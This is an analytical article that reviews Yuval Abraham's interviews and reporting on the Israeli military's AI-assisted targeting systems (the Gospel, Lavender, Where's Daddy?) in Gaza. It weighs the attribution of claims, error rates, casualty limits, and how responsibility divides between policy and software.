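# Yuval Abraham's interviews and talks on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

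## Who is Yuval Abraham, and where has he spoken about AI targeting?

Yuval Abraham, born in Beersheba in 1995, is an Israeli investigative journalist and film director. In November 2023 and April 2024 he published two articles on the software, some of it AI-based, that the Israeli military used to generate bombing targets in Gaza. Israel's bombing campaign there followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Broadcasters, magazines and podcasts have interviewed Abraham about his findings since the first article came out. The interviews are quicker to get through than the articles, which are long (+972 Magazine lists the second as a 42-minute read), but they are more loosely worded and easier to misquote.

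Abraham has reported for +972 Magazine and Local Call since 2019, at first mostly on Israel's occupation of the West Bank and East Jerusalem. He explained in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024) that Israeli and Palestinian journalists run the two as sister websites, with Local Call publishing in Hebrew, mainly for Israelis, and +972 in English. His first film, *No Other Land*, is about the Israeli state's demolition of Palestinian homes in Masafer Yatta, a group of West Bank villages. He made it with Basel Adra, Hamdan Ballal and Rachel Szor, and it won the Academy Award for best documentary in 2025. He and Szor then directed *NAZA* (2026), whose title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, the number of civilians the military expects to kill along with a target.

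Abraham has no inside experience of the systems he describes. The army assigned him to intelligence at 19, but he left the training course after a week and never did the job. He relies on sources, chiefly intelligence officers. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast episode from late 2025, he recalled that Palestinian journalists were already documenting the bombing from the ground, while hardly anyone was reporting critically on the Israeli military from within. He sought out sources to show that the killing of civilians followed from policy rather than a string of individual mistakes. He also disclosed a personal tie to the story in his first article. An Israeli strike on 22 October 2023 killed 21 relatives of his friend and colleague Ahmed Alnaouq. This doesn't make his reporting wrong, but he is not a detached technical expert and doesn't claim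 to be one.

### The two articles and the three systems

For *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in +972 Magazine at the end of November 2023, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They told him that the military had widened the range of things it would bomb and had raised the number of civilians it was prepared to kill in a strike. The wider range included family homes and what the military calls power targets, which are high-rises and public buildings. The sources said it bombed power targets to put pressure on civilians. They also said that an AI system, called Habsora in Hebrew and the Gospel in English, was producing targets faster than any human staff could. The military's spokesperson had already stated on 2 November that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". Abraham added the insiders' description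 of how people worked with it.

Four months later, Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) covered the targeting of people rather than buildings. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets described a system that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. They said officers could adopt its lists without closely checking why it had picked a given man, and that the military preferred to bomb these men at home. Abraham also shared the material with *The Guardian*, which published its own account.

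The three systems that come up in the interviews do different jobs. The Gospel uses AI to recommend buildings and other structures as bombing targets. Lavender is a machine-learning system, meaning software that picks up patterns from examples, and it rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? is a tracking system that alerts the military when a marked person enters his house. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) draws the same line between the Gospel, which lists structures, and Lavender, which rates people. (The organisation also assessed a tool that follows mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It hardly figures in what Abraham says.)

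The distinction between buildings and people is less clear when the target is a militant's home. In the 2023 article, the Gospel recommends strikes on the private homes of suspected operatives. In the 2024 article, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are the main explanation for such strikes. The date of an interview therefore helps show which system Abraham means. When he talks about AI in December 2023, he names only the Gospel, though he calls it "one of" the programs in use. From April 2024 on, he usually means Lavender.

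### The interviews, 2023 to 2026

The fullest written record from the first weeks is *Mass Assassination Factory*, an interview on the American news programme Democracy Now!, in which Amy Goodman let him answer at length. He described the Targets Division, which the military set up in 2019 to speed up the creation of targets, then power targets and the bombing of operatives' homes. He also replied to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, who had said the day before that Israel was able to fight Hamas while minimising harm to civilians. In the much shorter PBS interview, *Israel targets infrastructure in Gaza to ramp up civilian pressure on Hamas* (Bennett, Sagalyn and Warsi), the questions were about how many civilian deaths the military accepts, how the Gospel works and whether the military disputed any of the reporting. Abraham answered the last question, "Not directly." Two audio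 interviews cover the same article: *Looking at Israel's use of AI to select targets* (2023), from the Boston public radio station WBUR, and *Relaxed strike criteria, “power targets” and AI*, an *Irish Times* podcast presented by Pollak. A CNN interview in January 2024 focused on officers who were shocked by their orders.

The Lavender article led to another round of interviews in April 2024. For a newcomer, the best single source is CBC's *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* (2024), an episode of the Canadian daily podcast *Front Burner*. Jayme Poisson asked Abraham to explain Lavender "as simply as you can", and he also discussed its mistakes, Where's Daddy?, the limits on civilian deaths and his own feelings as an Israeli. She read him two statements by the military and asked for his reply, which is about as close as these interviews come to including the military's side.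 The New Yorker's interviewer spent less time on the technology and more on the people: who the sources were, who had decided to widen the target lists, how the military censor works, and the threats Abraham and his family received after he called for a ceasefire at the Berlin film festival. Channel 4 News in Britain also interviewed him that month, though a transcript is hard to find.

The +972 podcast is the most reflective and least adversarial of the interviews. Its host, Ben Reiff, is the magazine's deputy editor and had edited much of the work they discuss, and Abraham opens by thanking him for it. But Reiff does raise the standard complaints about anonymous sources with him. Abraham's latest appearances are connected with *NAZA*, which competed at the Venice film festival in September 2026. That month the Swedish daily *Dagens Nyheter* ran a piece by Helena Lindblad under a headline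 in which the film's two directors call for an end to the silence about mass surveillance and the bombing of Gaza.

| Date | Where | Who asked | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December 2023 | Democracy Now! | Amy Goodman | Full transcript, made in a rush and labelled so |
| 4 December 2023 | WBUR, *Here & Now* | Deepa Fernandes | Audio and a one-sentence description |
| 11 December 2023 | PBS NewsHour (Bennett and colleagues) | Geoff Bennett | Full transcript, partly machine-made |
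| Probably December 2023 | *The Irish Times*, *In the News* (Pollak) | Sorcha Pollak | 24 minutes of audio and a written summary |
| January 2024 | CNN, *Amanpour* | Bianna Golodryga | Video |
| 5 April 2024 | Democracy Now! | Not named in the summary | Summary; the page as first posted promised a transcript later |
| 8 April 2024 | CBC, *Front Burner* | Jayme Poisson | 29 minutes of audio; a copy of the transcript on a private blog |
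| April 2024 | The New Yorker | Name missing from the copy | Edited text of a phone call, copied in the AI Incident Database |
| Late 2025 | +972 Magazine, *The +972 Podcast* | Ben Reiff | Audio and an AI-made transcript |
| September 2026 | *Dagens Nyheter* | Helena Lindblad | Article in Swedish |

Nearly all of this material consists of other journalists interviewing Abraham. There are few recorded lectures, panels or audience discussions in which he talks about AI targeting. His best-known speech, in Berlin in February 2024, was about a ceasefire and the unequal lives of Israelis and Palestinians.

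The transcripts also need to be read with care. +972 asks readers to check its transcript against the audio before quoting. The blog copy of the CBC interview gives a bomb's weight as "£2,000", an obvious error for 2,000 pounds. A wrong digit in a casualty figure would be harder to catch, so the articles are the safer source for numbers.

### Telling three voices apart

Most of Abraham's longer answers mix his own opinion with what intelligence officers told him, and the broadcaster then adds a headline and a summary. The correct attribution can get lost in the process, as it did with "mass assassination factory," a phrase a former intelligence officer used to describe what the Gospel made possible. +972 put the phrase in its headline, in quotation marks. Goodman, introducing Abraham, credited it to a former intelligence officer, and Abraham told her that "according to sources" the system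 facilitates such a factory. But the Democracy Now! summary above the transcript attributes the phrase to Abraham himself.

The same sentence of that summary says he sees a "total disregard" for Palestinian life. That judgment is his own, and in the transcript he introduces it with "it's very clear to me". The summary also quotes him as saying that when a child dies in Gaza, somebody decided it was worth it. That idea came from another of his anonymous sources, who was talking about a three-year-old girl. Goodman read the source's words on air, and Abraham repeated the gist, referring back to her reading.

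Confusing Abraham's words with those of his sources misleads readers. An officer who calls his own workplace an assassination factory is giving evidence of how insiders saw it, but if the phrase is attributed to Abraham, it reads as only a critic's wording. Attributing Abraham's judgements to his sources would wrongly give those judgements the authority of insider testimony.

Abraham's wording usually shows whether he is reporting testimony ("one source said", "five sources") or giving his own opinion ("I think", "for me"). On CBC, Poisson asked about an officer's remark that the machine "did it coldly". Abraham explained the officer's reasoning, that after 7 October a machine was more reliable than grieving and angry people, and then used "for me personally" to introduce a quite different worry of his own. Someone skimming the transcript could easily mistake the officer's defence of the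 system for Abraham's view.

Some of Abraham's statements are inferences. He told Goodman that his sources on power targets had worked on them before the 2023 war, and that he had spoken to nobody who bombed such targets in the current one. He knew that towers had come down with families inside, and that the military had announced more than a thousand strikes on power targets. He concluded that these towers were among them, telling Goodman "I am assuming". The inference is reasonable, but no officer had confirmed it to him.

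By late 2025 Abraham has dropped many of these markers. On the +972 podcast he states as fact several things that he had attributed to sources on CBC, including how little checking officers had to do before accepting a name from Lavender. He may well have grown more certain, since he says that larger news organisations have confirmed much of the reporting. But a listener who starts with the podcast can't tell which claims rest on one officer and which on six without going back to the articles.

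Broadcasters' summaries are the least reliable of the three voices. WBUR describes the November article as showing how Israel uses AI to strike "non-military targets", while Pollak says the Gospel selects "military targets". Both are describing the same reporting, and much of the disagreement between Abraham and the military is about whether those targets were military. In April 2024 Democracy Now! wrote that Israel had used the Gospel to deliberately destroy civilian infrastructure in order to pressure Hamas. That combines two separate findings. Abraham's sources said that the military bombed power targets to put pressure on civilians, and that the Gospel sped up the production of targets. He reported both in one article, but the sources who explained the purpose of power targets were describing a tactic from earlier wars, not something the Gospel did. The same summary calls Where's Daddy?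 an AI system, though Abraham's article says only that it is automated. It also quotes him calling such systems "a danger to humanity", but leaves out the question he was answering and the rest of what he said.

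## How does he say AI changed the scale of killing?

Abraham says the Israeli military wanted to hit more targets in Gaza than its intelligence staff could find, and that AI let it find them. He applied this explanation to buildings in December 2023 and to people from April 2024.

### The Gospel and the shortage of targets

On Democracy Now!, Abraham discussed the 2014 war in Gaza, which lasted about 50 days. According to his sources, the military ran out of targets after roughly three weeks but still faced political pressure to keep bombing and to show the Israeli public a victory. In 2019 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, set up the Targets Division, where hundreds of soldiers developed algorithms and automated software to produce targets faster. A source who had served there said the division judged its people by the quantity of their targets, not the quality. The source also said the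 military believed in shocking guerrilla groups such as Hamas and Lebanon's Hezbollah, and that producing targets quickly was part of this.

By the start of December 2023 the division had produced 12,000 targets for the new war with the help of AI tools, the Gospel among them. That was about twice the number Israel had bombed in the whole of the 2014 war, and the division was now producing targets faster than the military could bomb them. (The 12,000 is a count of targets produced, not of strikes or deaths.)

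In the same interview Abraham explained power targets, a concept the military developed in 2014 for residential towers of perhaps eight to fourteen floors. Officially, each tower contains something military that justifies bringing down the whole building. Three sources who knew the tactic told him its real purpose was to make civilians feel that Hamas had lost control, so that they would pressure it. In 2021 Israel bombed nine of these towers, including one with the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, but it got the residents out first and killed none of them. In the first five days of the 2023 war the army announced strikes on 1,329 power targets, about half of everything it hit. Abraham's sources on the tactic knew it only from before that war, so his claim that the army now bombed such towers with families inside is an inference.

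What Abraham says about power targets doesn't depend on AI. The military bombed far more tower blocks in 2023 than in 2021 and, if his inference is right, no longer always evacuated them first. Tower blocks are easy to find, and commanders could have made both changes without new software.

### Lavender and the longer list

The military uses "human target" for a person it may assassinate at home even when civilians are present. Before October 2023, it applied the term only to a small number of senior commanders. After the Hamas attack, someone higher up extended it to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, regardless of age or importance. Abraham told The New Yorker that he didn't know whether officers or politicians gave the order. On CBC, he said the order covered between 30,000 and 40,000 people.

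For each man, intelligence staff had to establish that he belonged to a military wing, where he lived, how he communicated with the outside world, and when he was at home. Analysts could do that for a few dozen commanders, but not for tens of thousands of ordinary members, many of whom they had never tracked. Abraham often quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, which describes a "human bottleneck" that slows both finding and approving targets and proposes AI as the solution. The idea therefore predated the war by two years, though Abraham's sources say the army had not previously used Lavender so permissively.

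The military used Lavender to decide who was a militant. A data science team gave it information about people the military thought were militants, and it searched the rest of the population for people who resembled them. It used many small signs, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses every few months. Each sign raised or lowered a person's rating on a scale from 1 to 100.

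Officers set the threshold rating above which a person became a target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him that the total "changed all the time" with the threshold. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, and the system then sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers. The figure of 37,000 therefore depended partly on how many targets the army wanted, and shouldn't be read as the number of fighters the system found in Gaza.

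About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that nine in ten had a link to Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. From then on, the sources said, an officer only had to check that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each check, and said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. Officers could have looked up the intelligence behind a rating, but the procedure didn't require it.

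### Why the bombs fell on houses

Where's Daddy? supplied the last piece of information, the moment the man came home. Abraham's explanation for striking houses is mostly technical. His sources told him that everybody has a house, and that software can link a person to a house more easily than to an office, a military base or a moving car.

On the +972 Magazine podcast, he also said that rocket launchers, ammunition stores and tunnels might give the military a few hundred targets. But one source reasoned that if Hamas has 40,000 militants, there are 40,000 houses to bomb. An army that wants as many targets as possible will end up bombing people's homes, even if none of its planners set out to kill families. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

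The military also decided how many civilian deaths it would accept. One source said the limit in the first weeks was 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. Another said it was 15, then five, then higher again. They said the limit for low-ranking militants had been zero in earlier wars. The limit for senior commanders exceeded 100 several times, and a source said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. Witnesses to that strike counted between 50 and 70 dead on the first day, and residents kept digging out bodies for five days. Those accounts are consistent with a very deadly attack, but they don't establish that 300 people died.

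Abraham compares these limits with American ones, using figures given in 2021 by General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State. Gersten said the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission. The comparison is imperfect, because Gersten was describing general practice on the record, while the 300 is one anonymous officer's figure for one strike. Both are also limits on expected deaths, which can differ widely from actual deaths. Even so, loose wording can't explain the gap between the American limit of zero and the Israeli limit of 15 for the lowest-ranking men.

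The New York Times later found an order that supports the Israeli figure. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) reports that the military leadership allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, including those on the lowest-ranking fighters. Before the war, the limit was sometimes five and rarely reached ten. This prewar limit is a little less strict than the zero Abraham's sources remembered, but the increase is about as large.

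Abraham says the systems were in heaviest use for about two months. He attributes the decline to American pressure and to Israel having by then destroyed most of Gaza's houses and displaced most of its people. A system that links men to their homes is of little use once those homes are destroyed. One of his sources, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped much earlier, after a week or two, mainly to save munitions in case of a war with Hezbollah.

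### Working the numbers

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. If each check took an hour, they would need more than 460 days. This is only a rough indication of the time the army saved. The 20 seconds come from one man's description of his own work and don't include estimating civilian deaths, and nobody has shown that officers checked all 37,000.

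A 10% error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The 10% comes from a sample that Abraham describes only as "several hundred" people. If it was 300, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number wrongly marked could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. A check made at one threshold can't give the error rate at a lower one, where the matches are weaker. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in Lavender's training data. If the checkers were equally loose, the true share of civilians was above 10%. But on CBC, Abraham first described the 10% as people with a very loose connection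 to Hamas or none, and later simply as civilians.

Being marked did not mean being bombed, either. B. said that permission to strike remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and another officer, C., said that if one attack fell through he moved straight on, with "another 36,000 waiting". In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, Gabriel Colodro uses B.'s remark against Abraham's film. He argues that an army that wants to limit civilian harm has a reason to estimate it. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert he interviewed, said that AI can help planners choose a weapon and an angle of attack that spare the neighbours. Colodro is right that the army estimated civilian harm before it bombed a marked target, but how much this protected civilians depended on how many deaths were allowed. A strike on a house with one militant and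 ten of his relatives inside would fall within a limit of 20.

The largest number in the interviews comes from the podcast, where Abraham recalls telling his sources to multiply 40,000 houses by 20 people. The result is 800,000, more than a third of Gaza's population. It fairly illustrates the most deaths the rules would have allowed, but it is useless as an estimate of actual deaths, because the army could have reached it only by striking every house on the list and killing the full number permitted in each. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded a little over 72,000 deaths from every kind of attack by February 2026.

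### Was it the AI or the policy?

The New Yorker's interviewer asked Abraham whether the decision to put more people on the lists had come first, and AI had then been the only practical way to carry it out. Abraham called that "an accurate description". He does not treat AI as the only cause. In the Gospel article he named it alongside wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. On the podcast his three causes are the looser limits, the bombing of homes, and the use of AI to generate targets.

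The timing supports him on the policy, which did not require AI. Kingsley dates the order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths to 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the Hamas attack began and about two weeks before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. The next evening, another order limited the total number of civilians who could be endangered to 500 a day, and the leadership removed that limit two days later.

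The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, shows how much a change in the rules alone could increase the number of deaths. Before striking his home in 2014, the air force phoned neighbours with warnings and dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everyone got out alive, including him. On 10 October 2023, the air force gave no warning before it bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. He was senior enough to be a target in both wars, so Lavender doesn't help to explain the difference.

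AI more plausibly explains why the bombing could go on for so long. In a +972 essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why the number wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army hadn't approved that many. By 10 November, the army said it had struck 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that the intent to kill on a mass scale was there from the beginning and that AI supplied the means.

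His figures can be set beside those Abraham gave in December 2023:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 war, 51 days | About 6,000 | About 120 |
| First 48 hours of the 2023 war | 1,500 | 750 |
| First five days | About 2,660 | About 530 |
| First 35 days | 15,000 | About 430 |

The 6,000 is half of Abraham's 12,000, and the 2,660 is twice the number of power targets. These figures are rough, and the army may not have counted a "target" the same way each time. But they show that the bombing was fastest in the first two days, well before officers could adopt Lavender's lists automatically. The Gospel may have helped build the target list beforehand, so AI may have played a part in the opening days. Still, the Lavender procedure Abraham describes can't have caused the most intense bombing.

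Unlike in 2014, the military didn't run out of targets. In a separate investigation with more than 100 interviews, Kingsley found that the air force used up much of its prewar list within days, and that officers under pressure to propose new targets then turned to AI on a vast scale. This is close to Abraham's account. Kingsley also found that methods varied between units. Some confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas, but three officers said that in others, a listing in Lavender was enough.

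The dates Abraham's sources gave him are harder to reconcile. If E. is right that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, it was ending just as the army approved the lists. Another source said the tracking systems did not take in everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two men may have served in units that worked differently. But how much Lavender contributed depends heavily on which of them describes the general practice, and Abraham doesn't settle this in the interviews.

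The death toll doesn't settle the question either. The health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, which is no more than about one for each target struck. Many targets weren't occupied homes, and the count leaves out bodies still under the rubble, but the ratio shows that 15 or 20 deaths was a limit and not the usual result. Very deadly strikes were still common. Airwars, a conflict monitor in London whose data Kingsley used, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. Those figures are consistent with the looser limits, but they don't show how the military had found each target.

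Several writers hold human decisions almost entirely responsible. "The problem isn't with the AI," the technology reporter Brian Merchant said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. In his view, AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that any failure to hit the right people "must be blamed solely on human choices". But he accepts that technology can change the speed and scale of military action, and he thinks Israel used AI to expand its targeting rather than refine it, a view close to what Abraham told The New Yorker.

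B. gives the best evidence for treating policy as the main cause. When the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, he said, it became "really difficult" to attack, because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. Lavender and Where's Daddy? could still supply names and addresses, but officers could act on fewer of them. A stricter limit would have saved many lives without any change to the software.

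Policy and AI also made each other's effects worse. Brianna Rosen, a security scholar interviewed by Responsible Statecraft, pointed out that AI errors added to the effects of Israel's permissive reading of proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. If Lavender wrongly marks a civilian as a militant and the army accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill him, the strike can kill 21 civilians and no militants.

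Abraham says there was "no other way" than AI to mark more than 30,000 people and to know when each of them came home. That is convincing for this method, but an army can destroy a city without knowing who lives in it. *Yedioth Ahronoth* reported that Netanyahu told Halevi he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel answers that the army needed each strike to look like a separate, lawful decision, and that only AI could supply enough approved targets for that. He may be right, but then AI was necessary for bombing people by name, at home and with a legal file, not for mass killing.

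Abraham said in 2024 that the use of these systems fell after two months. If it did, most of the people killed in Gaza died after the period that his explanation fits best. The first six weeks account for about 15,000 of the 72,000 deaths recorded by February 2026, or roughly a fifth.

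## What does he see as the danger, and whom does he hold responsible?

Abraham thinks AI would be dangerous in this kind of war even if it made no mistakes. On CBC he called its errors a danger too, but said "the main danger is that they're getting it right so many times". By "right" he seems to mean that the man Lavender marks does belong to a military wing. Software that is usually right lets an army create tens of thousands of targets. He thinks this separates people from the emotional burden they ought to feel when they kill a man and his family at home.

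Better software wouldn't meet this objection, as some invented figures help to show. Suppose officers bomb the homes of 100 marked men, ten of them wrongly marked, and each strike also kills two bystanders. They would kill 210 civilians. With perfect software, they would bomb 90 homes and kill 180 civilians. Most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb men at home. Commanders who trusted the software more might also well use it to produce longer lists.

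But his emphasis varied. The same month, he told The New Yorker that the machines "got it wrong many times", and he urged other journalists to find out who the thousands of wrongly listed civilians were. Both statements can be true of a system that is right nine times in ten and marks 37,000 people, but the remedies would differ. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher whom Democracy Now! interviewed in August 2026, emphasizes error. She described targeting systems as chains of flawed algorithms that feed into one another, and said people tend to accept their recommendations without corroborating them. Better testing and slower checks would address much of her criticism but less of Abraham's, because he also objects to what the army can do when the system works.

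### The officer who preferred a machine

The officer who said the machine "did it coldly" had lost friends on 7 October. Abraham said on CBC that the officer described a mood of revenge in which intelligence officers felt they weren't striking enough. The officer thought it was better in those conditions to place the responsibility on a machine than on outraged people who might make even more mistakes. He was also glad that Lavender's 10% error rate was at least constant.

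The officer's argument is better than it may sound, because the officer was comparing Lavender with the people who would otherwise have done the work, not with an ideally calm analyst. The army had at least some measure of Lavender's errors. Abraham mentions no such figure for grieving officers, and nothing in his interviews shows that they would have been more accurate. If the order to target every militant was going to stand, and Lavender made fewer mistakes than the officers did, using it would have spared some civilians.

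But the error rate was probably not constant, since officers kept moving the threshold. Anger also still played a part after software began choosing the names. People still decided how many civilians could die in each strike, and one source told Abraham that revenge was part of the motive. The officer also considered only the feelings that make people kill more. Some of Abraham's other sources felt that what the army asked of them was wrong, and a procedure designed to exclude rage will also exclude that reluctance.

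Abraham's argument has a gap, because AI is not the only possible cause of the detachment he describes. Most of the officers he filmed for *NAZA* worked behind screens, far from the people they helped to kill, and would have done so without Lavender. Knowing more about the victims also didn't always restore the emotional burden. *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor's essay about their film, describes an officer who was aware in hundreds of cases of a family going about its life, with the television on or a baby crying, and cleared the strike anyway. Other men knew far less and were still haunted. Some of the sources for the Lavender article remembered the names of family members they had helped to kill.

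AI more clearly changed how many of these decisions one person could make. A source told Abraham that he had bombed dozens of houses a day and felt like a "human stamp" on Lavender's selections. Abraham asked him whether this had made Israelis safer. The man said maybe in the short term, but almost everyone still alive in Gaza had lost relatives, and the next Hamas would find it much easier to recruit. Abraham agrees, and told CBC that so much violence, with no political future offered to Palestinians, is "a recipe for disaster".

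### A number in every file

In an appearance on Democracy Now! on 5 April 2024, Abraham called these systems "a danger to humanity" and said that "AI-based warfare allows people to escape accountability." His CBC interview three days later best explains what he meant. In it, he described the danger as killing on a scale that people couldn't manage before, with a "detachment from human morality". The officer who wanted to place responsibility on a machine is an example of the escape from accountability.

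These remarks seem to conflict with something he said on Democracy Now! four months earlier. Five sources had told him that every target file included the number of civilians the strike was likely to kill. He concluded that the deaths were "not a mistake", because somebody had decided they were worth it. If every strike has such a record, it should be easier to hold people accountable, not harder.

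The two claims are compatible, because a file can contain a number without anyone having to answer for it. The data scientists trained Lavender but didn't choose which houses to bomb, and senior people set the limit on civilian deaths but didn't look at each family. The officer who approved the strike could say that the name came from the system and the number was within the limit. Everyone knew part of what was happening and could blame somebody else. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' co-director Abraham clashes with Israeli journalist over Gazan deaths* quotes an officer in *NAZA* as saying that "they never check" how many people a strike killed, though the military rejects his account. If he is right, nobody compared the predictions in the files with the results.

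"Not a mistake" also applies to fewer deaths than Abraham sometimes implies. It fits the relatives and neighbours, whom officers counted in advance. It doesn't fit a civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked, since his file would have listed him as the target. Abraham told The New Yorker about a strike on a house with two families inside, where the target turned out to be absent, and he called it a mistake. Accepting a bystander's death is a different wrong from failing to check whether the target is at home, though both are serious.

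Armies can also avoid accountability without AI. More than 500 Palestinian children died in the 2014 war. The military opened many investigations, but by Abraham's account only one led to an indictment, of three soldiers who had looted or helped with looting. The military would now find it hard to blame software, because it said in reply to *NAZA* that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes. If so, a person is responsible for each strike, even if they looked at the file only briefly.

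### Commanders before soldiers

Abraham focuses on policy because, as he said on the +972 Magazine podcast, a protocol implicates the people at the top, including the chief of staff and the prime minister. But he doesn't excuse the soldiers. He said some of his sources have committed crimes and are personally culpable, but "I'm not a prosecutor", and he would rather publish their evidence anonymously than not at all. Abraham and Szor defend the anonymity in *NAZA* in much the same way. The drawback is that anonymity promised to protect sources from retaliation may also help protect them from prosecution.

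He knows less about who gave the orders. In April 2024 he said he had yet to uncover who authorised the protocols. He bases his claim that they implicate Netanyahu on Netanyahu's position, not on a document that Netanyahu signed. Kingsley's later reporting supports part of the argument, as it traced the limit of 20 civilian deaths to the military leadership.

Abraham also told The New Yorker that there was "a lot of chaos" in how the army operated. Some junior officers thought it so outrageous to check only whether a target was male that they went against the protocol and checked more. Other people were more reckless than the rules allowed. Strikes expected to kill very large numbers of civilians used to need approval from the army's international law department, but sources told Abraham of a "trigger-happy" commander who authorised them without reporting to it. In areas the army had occupied,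 commanders opened fire without coordinating with the parts of the military that knew civilians were supposed to be there.

In 2026 he and Szor describe *NAZA* as a film about orders, policies and patterns of operation, "not deviations from them". But an army can have a permissive policy and also fail to restrain the people who exceed it. A commander who keeps numbers from the lawyers is deviating from the system and deserves blame of his own. The careful junior officers show that at least some people had room to do better, which weakens the excuse of anyone who took 20 seconds to decide whether a man should die because the protocol required no more.

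### Proportionality and the courts

Lawyers were not a reliable safeguard even when commanders consulted them. By Abraham's account, the international law department had originally allowed the military to kill civilians when targeting senior enemy commanders, and the wartime decision widened that category. Craig Jones studied the United States and Israel, and interviewed senior military lawyers at length for his book *The War Lawyers*. As Levin and Jones discuss in *Inside the Kill Chain* (2024), close supervision by lawyers hasn't necessarily made war less brutal.

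Abraham puts some of the blame on international law, which he thinks does not define excessive civilian harm clearly enough. Poisson read him a statement in which the military said it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. Abraham replied that this showed "how dangerous the principle of proportionality is". He argued that what counts as excessive depends on who defines it, and that after 7 October the military could claim that 300 civilian deaths were not excessive for one commander.

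He is right that the law sets no number, but his own reporting suggests that a number wouldn't be enough. The army had its own numbers, such as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant, and officers used them as permission. Proportionality requires judging whether a particular strike justifies the deaths it would cause, and a fixed allowance replaces that judgement. His sources also said it was "very clear" to them that the figures were completely disproportionate. If so, the law is clear enough in extreme cases, and the bigger problem is that nobody outside the army enforced it.

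Abraham told The New Yorker that many people hoped the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, would provide the accountability that the Israeli military would not. He expected Israel to announce its own investigations to keep both courts away, saying they can intervene only when a country is unable or unwilling to act itself. That rule applies to the ICC but not to the ICJ. He thought accountability inside the military was even less likely than before the war. The one difference, he said, was that Israel's leaders were "very, very afraid" of the courts.

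By late 2025 he was predicting how Israel would defend itself in The Hague. He said on the +972 Magazine podcast that it would admit to killing many civilians but claim a military objective each time, such as a suspect in one classroom of a school it had bombed. This complicates his earlier point about the target files. A prosecutor could use the expected number of deaths in a file to prove that officers knew civilians would die, but the file also names a target, which a defence lawyer could cite as proof that they were aiming at someone else.

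### An objective for every strike

Abraham thinks that having a military objective also helped soldiers justify the killing to themselves. He said on the podcast that air strikes killed most of the Palestinians who died, and that the pilots and intelligence staff behind them tend to come from Israel's centre-left, the people who had protested against Netanyahu in Tel Aviv. More right-wing soldiers often explained their actions in openly genocidal language, such as the idea that nobody in Gaza is innocent, but he said centre-left soldiers needed a militant to aim at. Even an unconvincing objective let them tell themselves they weren't murderers and accept almost any harm to civilians in pursuing it. He compared this to focusing on one tree and ignoring "the forest of genocide". He thinks the same reasoning allowed more Israelis to take part for longer and helped people abroad justify sending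 weapons and money.

Szor holds a similar view. As Driessen (2026) reports in *Yuval Abraham en Rachel Szor over NAZA*, an interview for the Dutch magazine *Filmkrant*, she and Abraham filmed in Tel Aviv partly because many officers belong to the progressive elite. These officers oppose the far-right government and call themselves left-wing. Szor said they may not act out of hatred but still take part in the killing, often from behind a screen.

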